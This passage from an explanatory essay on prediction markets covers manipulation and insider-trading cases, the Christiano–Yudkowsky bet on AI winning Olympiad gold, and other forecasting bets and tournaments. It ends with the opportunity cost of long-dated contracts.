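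Schwarz thinks the risk markets are the healthiest. During the 2026 Iran war, shipping companies and energy traders could use prices that were updated hourly. But a story has to be big news before it attracts enough traders, so the markets are better at tracking a known danger than at discovering a new one. The interest rate markets attract plenty of money but mostly provide the same information as futures prices and professional economists, only faster. Schwarz considers the 196 markets on tariffs the most valuable of the policy group, although they attracted only $144 million, about half as much as betting on the shutdown did.

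He then checked prices 7, 30 and 90 days before each market settled. Higher volume was associated with greater accuracy only in markets that lasted at least 90 days, which were about a quarter of the sample. He found no statistically significant relationship in shorter markets. Schwarz suggests that popular topics attract less-informed traders first and experts later. That would explain why the association appears only in long markets, but it could also appear if people bet more on long-running questions that are easier to answer. He also notes that a market can have high volume with few traders if each bets thousands of dollars.

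In his figures, prices in the useful markets became more accurate until early 2025 but have not improved since, even as trading on sports grew enormously. The median useful market now attracts about $42,000, down from $81,000 around the 2024 election. These figures give no reason to think that growth alone will solve the problem.

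## Can money or inside information distort a market price?

The median useful market attracts only about $42,000, so someone may not need to be rich to change its price. For example, the contractor building Ana and Ben's tram line might want lenders to think it will probably open on time. He can raise the price by buying contracts, but other traders may bring it back down.

### Why manipulators can attract informed traders

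Suppose the evidence supports a 65% chance, and the contractor pushes the price from 65 to 85 cents in an LMSR market with *b* = 250. He pays $212 for 279 Yes contracts that are worth $181 on average, so he expects to lose $31. Someone who knows the evidence can push the price back to 65 cents by buying 279 No contracts for $67. These are worth $98 on average, so she expects to gain the $31 he loses. To keep the price at 85 cents, he has to pay again each time someone corrects it.

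*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a manipulator who wants the price to be near a target that the other traders don't know. If the other traders expect the target to be ten points too high on average, they allow for that, and the average bias has no effect. The part of the bias they can't predict works like the trades of noise traders. Informed traders can profit from it, so they have more reason to do research, and prices can become more accurate on average.

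Hanson writes in *Rah Price Manipulators* (Overcoming Bias) that if everyone else's trades are already fixed, each contract a manipulator buys raises the price. But if people know beforehand that someone may try to manipulate the market, they can prepare to bet against him, though Hanson says this is no absolute guarantee.

The argument holds only if some traders notice that the price is wrong, know more than the manipulator's trades seem to reveal, and have enough money to bet against him. If nobody has studied the tram line, people may assume that the contractor is buying because he knows something. One of Hanson's readers asked how a real insider could ever move a price if a manipulator couldn't, since the two look alike to everyone else. Traders who can't tell them apart have to give some weight to both, which gives the manipulator some influence.

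### What happened in experiments

Hanson, Oprea and David Porter tested the idea in a laboratory in 2006. Traders held private clues about an asset's value, and some also earned a bonus if its price was higher. These manipulators made higher offers, but the other traders adjusted the prices at which they were willing to trade. Market prices were no less accurate than without manipulators. The other traders can make this adjustment only if they expect biased offers.

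In a later experiment by Oprea, Porter and colleagues, *Can Manipulators Mislead Market Observers?* (2008), some traders tried to manipulate prices to influence the forecasts of people watching the market. The researchers found no evidence that this made the observers' forecasts less accurate.

Manipulators can do harm even if prices stay accurate. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) reports an experiment in which managers chose policies with the help of a market. When manipulators were present, the managers underused the information in prices. Suspecting manipulation led them to choose worse policies even when there was none.

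The largest field test is less reassuring than the laboratory results. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) randomly divided 817 markets on Manifold, the play-money site, into three groups. They pushed the price up by five percentage points in the first group, down by five in the second, and left the third alone. This created a ten-point gap between the first two groups. The gap was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

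Some markets recovered much better than others. The table shows how much of the gap had disappeared after a week.

| Feature of the market | Markets with it | Markets without it |
|---|---|---|
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| Same question on Metaculus | 47% | 23% |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% | 17% |
| At least the median total trading | 31% | 19% |

Only the difference for recent trading is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but all four differences fit the theory. For instance, a forecast on Metaculus gives traders a reason to think the Manifold price is wrong.

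The recovery may be incomplete because traders have limited money and dislike risk. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, they therefore bet against an overpriced contract only until the extra risk outweighs the expected profit. In a simulation with 11 traders whose beliefs ranged evenly from 0% to 100%, they reversed only about 40% of a five-point push to the price. They reversed less if they also treated the price as evidence.

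These markets were very small, with 27 traders on average. The researchers left out any market where moving the price by five points would have cost more than 200 units of Manifold's currency, then worth $2. They later spent an average of $15.72 per market to move prices by four points in 110 markets whose currency people could exchange for dollars. The effect again faded but was still visible after six days.

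A big market isn't necessarily safer from manipulation. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest, though they haven't tested it, that a manipulated price change of the same size might last longer in a big market than in a small one, because reversing it would cost more and traders might be more likely to think it reflected real information.

*A failed attempt at market manipulation* (Sethi, 2024) describes a case in a large market. On a Friday in September 2024, a group of Polymarket traders bet heavily on Kamala Harris, and one of them staked about $2.5 million. Polymarket also listed a side bet on whether she would be the favorite for most of the three hours from noon. One trader had bought about 140,000 contracts in the side bet at an average of 8 cents each, and would have gained about $130,000 if she had been the favorite for long enough.

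The attempted manipulation failed, so other traders evidently had enough money to resist it. But the group lost only a few thousand dollars because it could recover most of what it had spent on Harris contracts. The potential gain was much larger than that loss, so someone else may well try the same thing. Sethi, an economist at Barnard College, wants Polymarket to stop listing bets on its own prices.

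### The trader who bet millions on Trump

A few weeks later, people suspected manipulation in the other direction. Trump's price on Polymarket rose from 50.8 cents on October 6 to 60.1 cents later that month, according to a comment on the LessWrong post *Isn't this just someone rich, spending money*. Four accounts were buying huge amounts of Trump contracts. Sethi told the Wall Street Journal that manipulation probably explained the high price.

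The accounts belonged to one French trader, who had spent more than $45 million, according to The Block's *Polymarket claims no evidence of market manipulation in US election bets*. The trader, who called himself Théo, told the Journal that he had "absolutely no political agenda" and only wanted to make money (Fortune, 2024). Crane and Strumpf recount that Sethi withdrew his suggestion two weeks after making it, once the trader's identity and motive were known.

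Théo thought that polls were missing Trump supporters who wouldn't reveal their choice or take part. Kiwiblog's *A whale on a prediction market* (2024) quotes his proposal to ask people how they expected their neighbors to vote. A shy Trump supporter might answer that question more freely, and people who refuse to take part can still be counted through their neighbors. Théo told the Journal that he had commissioned such polls from a major pollster. He kept the results private, so other traders could see his purchases but couldn't check his evidence.

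CoinDesk (2024) argued against the manipulation theory by noting that Trump's odds were similar across exchanges on October 21: 59.9% on Polymarket, 58% on Kalshi, 56% on PredictIt and 55% on Betfair. But these prices weren't independent, because traders can profit from gaps between exchanges. Someone who bought Trump for 55 cents on Betfair and Harris for 40 cents on Polymarket would pay 95 cents for a near-certain dollar. Such trades bring prices together, whether or not the original price was right. Astral Codex Ten's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced* suggests that the other exchanges probably followed Polymarket.

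Trump's lead over Harris grew about half as much on PredictIt, where nobody could bet more than $850 on a contract. This could mean that much of the rise on Polymarket had nothing to do with Théo, or that PredictIt traders were copying Polymarket's price.

Early reports put Théo's profit at almost $50 million, and CryptoSlate's *French trader netted $79 million from Donald Trump wagers on Polymarket* later gave a higher figure. Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets for the Win* (2024) credits him with making the price more accurate, but a single election result is weak evidence for that. The case is better evidence of how hard it is to tell an informed trader from a manipulator. Even Sethi, who had co-written a study of an apparent manipulation attempt in the 2012 presidential race, misread this case.

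### Insider trading

Théo said he had paid for his own research, which is what prediction markets are supposed to reward. Insiders usually get their information from their jobs. Suppose a tram engineer learns that the brakes have failed a safety test and buys "No" contracts. Her purchase lowers the price, which makes it a better forecast, but she profits at the expense of people who couldn't have known about the test.

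Those people may stop trading. Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom worked out a model in 1985 that shows why. Suppose Ben offers to buy and sell tram contracts when the public evidence supports 50%. A share *m* of his customers already know the outcome, and the rest are equally likely to buy or sell. If the line will open, the chance that his next customer buys is *m* + (1 − *m*)/2, or (1 + *m*)/2. If it won't open, the chance is (1 − *m*)/2. After a purchase, the probability that the line will open is therefore

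((1 + *m*)/2) / ((1 + *m*)/2 + (1 − *m*)/2) = (1 + *m*)/2.

Ben has to charge at least this much to avoid losing money on average. By the same reasoning, he can pay no more than (1 − *m*)/2 when he buys. If 10% of his customers are insiders, he sells at 55 cents and buys at 45. If 40% are, he sells at 70 and buys at 30. As trading becomes more expensive, ordinary customers leave, which raises the share of insiders and further widens the gap between the two prices.

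Several winning streaks have made people suspect that insider trading is common on Polymarket. Dubach's *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* reports that in December 2025, one account won 22 of 23 bets on Google's annual search rankings and made $1.15 million in less than a day. No regulator had charged anyone over those trades. Inkl's *Polymarket faces fresh insider trading scrutiny* (2026) reports an allegation that 152 accounts made $8 million on US military markets.

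About two weeks before the US raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, someone opened an account that made more than $400,000 on a $32,000 investment, according to Sethi's *Guessing Games*. The account bet only on Venezuela, and its owner made no more trades after the Maduro contracts paid out. US prosecutors later charged an Army special forces sergeant with using classified information to win $409,000 on Maduro's capture, according to MyToken's *Prediction Markets' Manipulation Problem Deepens as France Probes Weather Rigging*.

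Better forecasts aren't always in the public interest. If a soldier bets that a secret raid will happen and this raises the market price, the target could see the rise and be warned.

The belief that insiders are common also makes manipulation easier. Polymarket's transactions are public but its traders are mostly anonymous, so people look for accounts that behave like insiders and copy their trades. On January 14, 2026, a new account spent more than $40,000, at an average of 15.6 cents per contract, on contracts that would pay out if the United States struck Iran that day. The price rose as high as 55 cents, but there was no strike and the contracts became worthless.

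Sethi thinks the trader probably knew of a real plan that officials postponed. But he points out that the same person could have used another account to bet against a strike at the higher prices and made a profit overall. Hanson's theory relies on other traders betting against a manipulator. In that case, though, traders who mistook the manipulator for an insider would have helped push the price up.

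### Changing the outcome

Some traders can affect the event they bet on. On April 15, 2026, someone bet $119 on an unusually high temperature in Paris and reportedly made $21,398, according to AllMind's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet*. Those odds imply that other traders put the chance at about half of 1%. France's weather service complained to the police after detecting a suspicious temperature spike at Charles de Gaulle Airport, whose sensor readings settled the bet. If someone tampered with the sensor, the contract was a forecast of the sensor's reading rather than the weather.

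In another 2026 case, researchers from Stanford and Singapore Management University studied 16,000 Polymarket contracts on whether bitcoin would rise or fall over five minutes. They found bursts of trading on Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, that briefly moved bitcoin's price just before contracts settled. If bitcoin is up by only a dollar with two seconds left, a small sale can push the price below its starting point, so that bets on a fall win.

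*Polymarket's Five-Minute Markets Open to Manipulation, Paper Finds* (Castro, 2026) reports that a small group may have earned $8.2 million this way, mostly from retail traders. Singapore Management University's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* estimates that ordinary participants lost much less, $1.28 million, to more sophisticated traders. The two figures are hard to reconcile, but both accounts describe the same weakness in the contracts.

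After the Paris case, Polymarket switched to a sensor at another airport but let the earlier payouts stand, according to AllMind's *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?*. The switch may deter the same trick, but someone could still tamper with the new sensor. Macey and Enriques (2026) would have exchanges and the CFTC bar contracts like the Paris one, where traders can control a narrow outcome, and contracts on events that give people strong incentives to cause harm or leak secrets. They would still let traders use information they obtained lawfully.

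The CFTC's December 2026 ban on contracts about player injuries and referees' decisions fits this approach, since one person can often cause either. The agency had by then become friendlier to these markets. It had withdrawn its 2024 proposal on event contracts and dropped its appeal against Kalshi, according to CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026).

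Prediction markets help most when someone has private information, so banning every contract that an insider could exploit would remove many of the most useful ones.

### A sale that didn't count

A trader can also predict an event correctly and lose because of how the platform applies its rules. In 2026, Polymarket users bet on whether Strategy, a company that holds large amounts of bitcoin, would sell some. One trader bet on a sale after the company transferred $30 million of bitcoin to a trading service. Strategy then disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoin between May 26 and May 31.

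Traders who thought the rules required only that a sale had occurred expected the contract to pay out. Value the Markets' *Polymarket Faces Manipulation Allegations Over Bitcoin Betting Dispute* reports that the contract stayed open after the disclosure. Polymarket eventually resolved it as No, according to Castro.

A price therefore depends both on how likely an event is and on how likely the platform is to count it. If traders are 95% sure that a company has sold bitcoin, and 80% sure that the platform will count the sale, the contract is worth about 76 cents. A reader who takes that as a 76% chance of a sale will greatly underestimate how sure traders are that it happened. The same problem can affect bets and tournaments, but Ana and Ben chose Cara as their judge and can ask her about an unclear case before they sign.

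### Who can turn away a suspicious trade?

Ben can refuse Ana's bet if he suspects she has a friend at the transit agency. Traders on an order book can withdraw their offers, but the exchange will match an order with any offer that remains, whatever the buyer's motive. An automatic market maker has to sell to everyone. If cautious traders leave, fewer people remain to correct a distorted price.

A tournament organizer can accept a suspicious forecast and give it little weight. In the earlier example, the weighted average of Ana, Ben, Cara and Dana's forecasts was 71.4%. If a newcomer enters 1% and her forecast gets the same weight as Ben's, the average falls to 62.6%. If it gets a tenth of his weight, the average falls only to 70.4%. The organizer still has to stop her from opening fifty accounts, since extra accounts cost her nothing if entry is free.

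If the newcomer is the engineer who knows that the brakes failed, a tournament that gives newcomers' forecasts little weight would barely change its overall forecast. In a market, she could push the price down as far as her money allowed.

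## What does each method show about who disagrees, and over what?

Suppose ten people trade contracts on whether Ana and Ben's tram line will open on time, and the price is 50 cents. All ten may be unsure, or five may be certain that it will and five certain that it won't. The price alone isn't enough to tell which, because it is at best an average of traders' beliefs. The table shows three groups that produce the same price if each trader has $100 and logarithmic utility.

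| Beliefs | Price | Yes contracts held |
|---|---|---|
| All ten at 50% | 50 cents | 0 |
| Five at 60%, five at 40% | 50 cents | 200 |
| Five at 100%, five at 0% | 50 cents | 1,000 |

The number of contracts people hold is an unreliable clue to how much they disagree. Ten traders with $500 each, split between 60% and 40%, would also hold 1,000 Yes contracts.

A tournament organizer can publish all ten forecasts, so anyone can see whether they form two clusters. If she publishes only the median, readers learn no more about the disagreement than they would from a market price.

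Ana and Ben's agreement shows who disagrees and exactly what test they disagree about, but not how far apart their views are or whether anyone else agrees with either of them.

### Would an AI win Olympiad gold by 2025?

People have used versions of all three methods to predict whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school students get two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each. In November 2021, two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, were arguing about how suddenly AI would become powerful. They settled on a bet about whether an AI would win gold at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025.

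Christiano published the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He gave an AI an 8% chance of winning gold and a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem. Yudkowsky said at least 16% for gold, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%, and gave no figure for the hardest problem. They staked no money, and the winner would only get credit for the better forecast.

Because both men published their probabilities, readers learned more than they would from an ordinary bet. Under the Even Odds rule with a $100 cap, Yudkowsky would have staked $1.92 against Christiano's $14.08, at an implied probability of 12%. Someone who saw only those stakes would know that one man put the probability of gold above 12% and the other put it below, but not that one estimate was twice the other.

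### The market's price and the traders' reasons

A reader opened a market on the bet at Manifold, the play-money site. It would resolve Yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. The table gives prices from copies of Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* and from comments people wrote at the time.

| Date | Price of Yes | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
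| Early 2022 | 58%, then 40% | One trader bet the price down |
| July 2024 | 69% | A Google DeepMind system reached silver-medal standard |
| Autumn 2024 | 70–72% | OpenAI had released a model that reasons at length |
| January 2025 | 81–85% | OpenAI had announced a stronger one |
| July 2025, just before the result | 40–45% | Months had passed without a gold |
| July 19, 2025 | 93% | OpenAI announced a gold-medal score |

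The price fell by about half in the first half of 2025, shortly before AI systems won gold. A commenter on *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025) thought the decline showed that many people didn't expect a gold within the next few months. The public AI models were also doing only moderately well on olympiad problems, while the systems that won gold were still secret.

Traders had several other reasons for doubt, which nobody could have worked out from the price. In comments on Manifold in autumn 2024, some worried that the problems would happen to be hard for machines, that an AI would need more than the allowed time, or that DeepMind wouldn't bother to enter. A trader who was 90% sure that an AI could win gold, but only 50% sure that a company would announce a qualifying attempt, would have valued the contract at 45 cents. So would a trader who was 45% sure that an AI could win gold and had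 no other doubts.

Traders also disagreed about the rules. In January 2025, one trader argued on Manifold that a new model should count if it won gold on the 2024 problems without having seen them. Another disagreed and bet 10,000 units of play money on No. Christiano then told them he would consider only the 2025 contest. Manifold had already closed a cash-prize version of the market because the criteria weren't precise enough.

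The two bettors hadn't agreed on quite the same event. Christiano meant an AI built before the 2025 contest, but Yudkowsky had referred to the ability existing by the end of 2025. In a comment shortly before the contest, Christiano wrote that he would have given Yudkowsky's looser version about a 10% chance, and that if Yudkowsky claimed victory on those terms, "we just weren't predicting the same event."

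Polymarket listed a contract on the same question and relied on two outside bodies, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad, to confirm a win. According to Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, 929 traders exchanged about $1 million, and in late trades a No share cost 99.9 cents. The Grand Challenge counted only systems that their developers had openly released before the contest, and the companies that reached gold had kept theirs private. Traders in the two markets were betting on different rules, but a reader who compared the prices after the medals might have concluded that they sharply disagreed about whether an AI had won gold.

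### What the tournament revealed

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in a long-run forecasting tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters gave an AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold by July 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. A single figure for everyone would have hidden this difference between the groups. Across four AI benchmarks, including the Olympiad, superforecasters gave the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

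Tournament participants were also asked in which year an AI would first win gold. Forecasts of a date can hide disagreement too. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reproduces a series of median forecasts for the date, which moved from 2043 in July 2021 to 2029 a year later and 2026 by July 2024. A median of 2029 puts half the probability before 2029, which is compatible with either a 5% or a 40% chance of gold by 2025.

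### The result

In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an AI had scored 35 points out of 42, the threshold for gold. Olympiad officials graded Google's answers, and three former medalists graded OpenAI's. Both systems solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, which was the hardest. The Manifold market resolved Yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

Christiano therefore lost on gold, but his 4% forecast about the hardest problem held up. That forecast had come close to failing in 2024, when Google DeepMind's silver-medal system solved four problems, including the sixth (*AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, 2024). Under Christiano's rule, however, the third problem counted as the hardest that year, because it was in combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement) and the sixth was in algebra.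 The system didn't solve the third. It also took up to three days on some problems, far longer than contestants get.

His more detailed beliefs were fairly accurate too. He had thought that if an AI won gold, it would probably be a traditional theorem-proving program in a year with a low threshold. He also thought a language model was very unlikely to solve a hard combinatorics problem. The 2025 winners were language models, so he was wrong about the type of system, but the one problem they missed was in combinatorics.

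### How much did the result prove?

We can measure how strongly a result favors one forecaster over another by dividing the probabilities they gave to what happened. Yudkowsky gave a gold medal a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, so the gold medal favors Yudkowsky by a factor of 2. A result without gold would have favored Christiano by a factor of 92/84, or about 1.1.

Researchers often express these factors in bits by taking their base-2 logarithms. One bit doubles the odds in someone's favor, two bits multiply them by four, and bits from unrelated questions can be added together. Yudkowsky earned log₂(16/8) = 1 bit, and Christiano would have earned log₂(92/84) = 0.13 bits. Each figure is the difference between their logarithmic scores, in a different unit.

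The table compares several 2022 forecasts with Christiano's 8%. A positive number means that the outcome favors the forecast in that row.

| Forecast of gold | Probability | Bits if gold | Bits if no gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | −1.80 | +0.09 |
| Subject experts | 8.6% | +0.10 | −0.01 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | +1.00 | −0.13 |
| Manifold, early 2022 | 40% | +2.32 | −0.62 |

The market did best, but this is weak evidence that markets forecast better than tournaments, because it is only one event and the early price depended on very little trading, since a single person had just moved it by 18 points. If that person had kept selling until the price reached 5%, the market would have done worse than Christiano.

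In this bet, Yudkowsky would probably lose a little credit but had a small chance of gaining much more. On average, the result would favor Christiano by only 0.04 bits if his 8% was right, or Yudkowsky by 0.05 bits if his 16% was right. They would have needed roughly 65 to 85 unrelated bets of this kind before an onlooker could expect the results to favor one of them by 10 to 1. Christiano recognized the problem and wrote that he would have liked a bigger set of bets.

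A market can turn these factors into differences in wealth. Suppose both men start with $1,000 and have logarithmic utility. At a price of 12 cents, Yudkowsky buys about 379 contracts for $45. After a gold medal, he has $1,333 and Christiano has $667, so Yudkowsky's opinion carries twice as much weight as Christiano's in the next market. If there is no gold medal, Christiano finishes with about 1.1 times as much money as Yudkowsky.

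Christiano at first suggested something like a factor of 2, meaning that an onlooker who had trusted both men equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. A commenter objected that a factor of about 1.05 would be more reasonable because neither man had spent much time on the question, and Christiano largely agreed. The factor of 2 compares two numbers that people produced in a few hours, and those numbers may have had little to do with their broader views of AI.

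The way they chose the question also matters, because a forecaster will look worse on questions an opponent selects than on a random sample. Christiano's first reaction in 2021 was that gold by 2025 was out of reach, and he raised his estimate after looking at old problems and medal thresholds. In 2025 he attributed his initial mistake partly to his own experience of the contest, which made the problems seem harder for machines than they were, and partly to Yudkowsky having picked the claim he most disagreed with.

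### When the question stands in for a larger one

Christiano and Yudkowsky used the Olympiad as a proxy, meaning a question that would be settled soon and that they hoped would inform a larger one. Christiano said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution) by 2040 from 25% to 40%. To be consistent with his 8% forecast of a gold medal, a failure would have lowered that probability only to about 24%.

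He also thought a gold medal might raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", in which AI becomes powerful very suddenly, from 30% to 50%. But he warned that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He thought it was weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because theorem proving had attracted little investment. When the result came, one reader of the original post admitted they had lost track of which views had led to the disagreement.

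People who agreed that an AI would win gold also disagreed about what it would mean. *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes an even-money bet made in 2023. The bettor believed that once AI beat humans at math, humans would have no other fundamental advantage. Several readers expected him to win but didn't accept that conclusion. They pointed out that a program can check a formal proof automatically, so an AI could become excellent at math through practice, as earlier systems did at Go, and remain poor at most other things. Christiano, whose position was closer to the bettor's, wrote that if an AI won gold in 2023, he would expect transformative AI well before 2030.

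The medal was an especially poor test in 2025. *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains why using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. Five of the problems were easy or medium, which had happened only once before since 2000, and earlier AI systems could already solve problems that hard. The remaining problem was far harder than anything an AI had solved. So systems with very different abilities could all have scored 35. Epoch AI found more evidence of improved reliability, since both systems wrote five complete proofs with no second chance.

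This is consistent with the calculation in bits, because Yudkowsky's forecast was better whether or not the problems were easy. But the medal was weak evidence of new mathematical ability. AI systems have since gone well beyond contest problems, so the people who expected much more were right, though they couldn't have shown that from the medal.

### Simon, Ehrlich and the price of metals

The most famous proxy bet has the same weakness. The biologist Paul Ehrlich argued that population growth would exhaust the world's resources and cause famine. The economist Julian Simon thought people would respond to shortages by finding new supplies and substitutes, and would become better off. In 1980 Simon offered to bet that raw materials would get cheaper. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and bought $200 worth of each on paper. If the metals cost more than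 $1,000 after ten years, adjusted for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay it.

By 1990 the world had over 800 million more people, but the price of the metals had fallen to about $424. Ehrlich sent Simon a check for $576.07.

Simon won the bet, but the dates helped him. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, in *Luck or Skill?* (2010), repeated the wager for other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. Metal prices also depend on recessions, wars and cartels. The 1985 collapse of an international agreement that had propped up the price of tin, for example, had nothing to do with whether population growth makes people poorer.

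A win for Ehrlich wouldn't have settled the dispute either. Metals can become more expensive because people are getting richer and building more, which is compatible with Simon's view. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new bet on 15 trends, such as global temperature and the amount of cropland per person. Simon refused because the trends didn't directly measure human welfare. The two sides could agree on what would happen to a trend and still disagree about whether it mattered.

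### Bets on a list of tasks

Betting on several things at once can make a proxy less dependent on luck. In April 2022, Matthew Barnett, who later bet Caplan on exam results, and Tamay Besiroglu published *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can. They offered to bet up to $1,000 at even odds that no more than one of seven milestones would occur before 2026. The milestones included Olympiad gold, high scores on two written tests, and a robot that could reliably wash dishes and put them away. Barnett conceded in March 2023, almost three years early, and Besiroglu that December.

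A list doesn't help much if its items tend to succeed together. A better language model could pass both written tests, and those two results would settle the bet even if robots hadn't improved.

Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, chose a more demanding list. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* gives the terms of their bet. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by that date. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning almost any new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and producing over 10,000 lines of bug-free code. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to one that Brundage chooses.

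Brundage needs a chance of winning above 91% to expect a gain at these odds. Marcus, like Cowen in his bet on unemployment, needs only a chance above 9%, so his acceptance reveals very little. The two men later added a note asking readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

They also pledged to donate their stakes whatever happens, so the result decides only who chooses the charities. If both would have given the same amounts anyway, the odds are still 10 to 1, because Brundage risks control of $20,000 to gain control of $2,000. But losing the bet costs neither of them any extra money.

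The bet runs until the end of 2027, and the judges may take months more to decide. Three of the ten tasks are writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays and making Nobel-caliber discoveries, all with little or no human involvement. Even if AI does the other seven, Brundage needs one of these three to win. AI systems have become much better at long programs and formal proofs since 2024, so the result may depend on how the judges rate a novel. One reader objected that these three tasks would show far more than general intelligence, since very few people can do any of them. If Brundage loses because the screenplays aren't good enough, Marcus will have won without showing that AI lacks the general intelligence they were arguing about.

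Some evidence also suggests that skill on short-term questions is a poor guide to who is right on long-term ones. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the questions that had resolved and their estimates of long-run risks to humanity.

### Searching for the source of a disagreement

People who disagree can look for a question to bet on whose answer would bring their views closer together. Suppose Ana and Ben discuss their forecasts for the tram line and discover that they disagree only about whether it will pass a safety inspection in October. Both think the line has a 90% chance of opening on time if it passes and a 10% chance if it fails. But Ana thinks it has an 87.5% chance of passing, and Ben thinks 50%, so their overall forecasts are 80% and 50%. Once they know the inspection result, they will agree on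 the chance of the line opening on time.

Another question could be just as informative about the tram line without reducing their disagreement. Suppose both give the city council a 60% chance of approving extra money. Ana thinks the line has a 90% chance of opening on time with the money and 65% without it, while Ben puts those chances at 60% and 35%. The vote will change both forecasts by the same amount, leaving them 30 points apart either way. They should therefore look for a question to which they expect different answers but whose implications they agree on. Researchers often call such a question a crux.

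Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find events to bet on. Yudkowsky named several that he thought were more likely in Christiano's view of the future than in his own, such as the world economy doubling in four years before AI destroyed the world, or a company spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Christiano was willing to bet on rapid growth but didn't expect $10 trillion training runs before AI became dangerous. However, Yudkowsky would win the growth bet only when the end of the world was so close that the growth could no longer happen first. Christiano wrote in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that many other questions bore on their deeper disagreement, but they couldn't find one on which their forecasts differed.

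The Forecasting Research Institute organized a more systematic search in 2023, bringing together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were skeptical of the danger (Rosenberg et al., 2024, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The worried group's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 20%, and the skeptics' was 0.12%. For eight weeks, both groups read about the subject, discussed it and forecast the answers to shorter-term questions that might explain the difference.

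After weeks of paid discussion, neither group had moved far toward the other, and they couldn't find a near-term event that would settle much of their argument. One of the best short-term questions they found was whether, before 2030, independent evaluators would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that the answer could be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

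The discussions did help locate the disagreement. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly everything by 2100, so they weren't mainly arguing about whether powerful AI was possible. Their forecasts of harm were also much closer over a longer period. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause human extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Much of the gap for 2100 therefore seems to come from how quickly they expect serious harm and which outcomes count as a catastrophe.

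## What happens when money is tied up for years?

If a contract costs 50 cents and a trader thinks it has a 60% chance of paying $1, she expects to gain 10 cents, or 20%, whether the question resolves tomorrow or in five years. Over five years, that is only 3.7% a year. A government bond paying 4% a year would earn her 21.7% over the same period with almost no risk, so she should buy the bond even if she is sure the contract is underpriced.

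A trader who buys a prediction market contract gives up the return her money could have earned elsewhere, which is the contract's opportunity cost. Bettors face the same cost if a third person holds their stakes, but forecasters who stake no money don't.

### Prices that nobody corrects

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, worked out when a trader who cares only about her average gain will stay out of a market. Suppose $1 invested elsewhere would grow to $*b* by the time the question resolves. If she believes the probability of Yes is *q*, she buys Yes if its price *p* is below *q*/*b*, buys No if its price, 1 − *p*, is below (1 − *q*)/*b*, and otherwise stays out.

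At 4% interest over ten years, *b* is 1.48. A trader who thinks the event has a 5% chance would buy Yes only below 3.4 cents. She would buy No only below 64 cents, so Yes would have to cost more than 36 cents. If everyone agreed with her, the price could still stay at 30 cents for months, because nobody would expect to beat 4% interest by betting against it. The table gives the range of prices that a trader would leave alone if she could earn 4% elsewhere.

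| Her belief | One year | Five years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8 to 8.7 cents | 4.1 to 22 cents | 3.4 to 36 cents |
| 50% | 48 to 52 cents | 41 to 59 cents | 34 to 66 cents |
| 95% | 91 to 95.2 cents | 78 to 95.9 cents | 64 to 96.6 cents |

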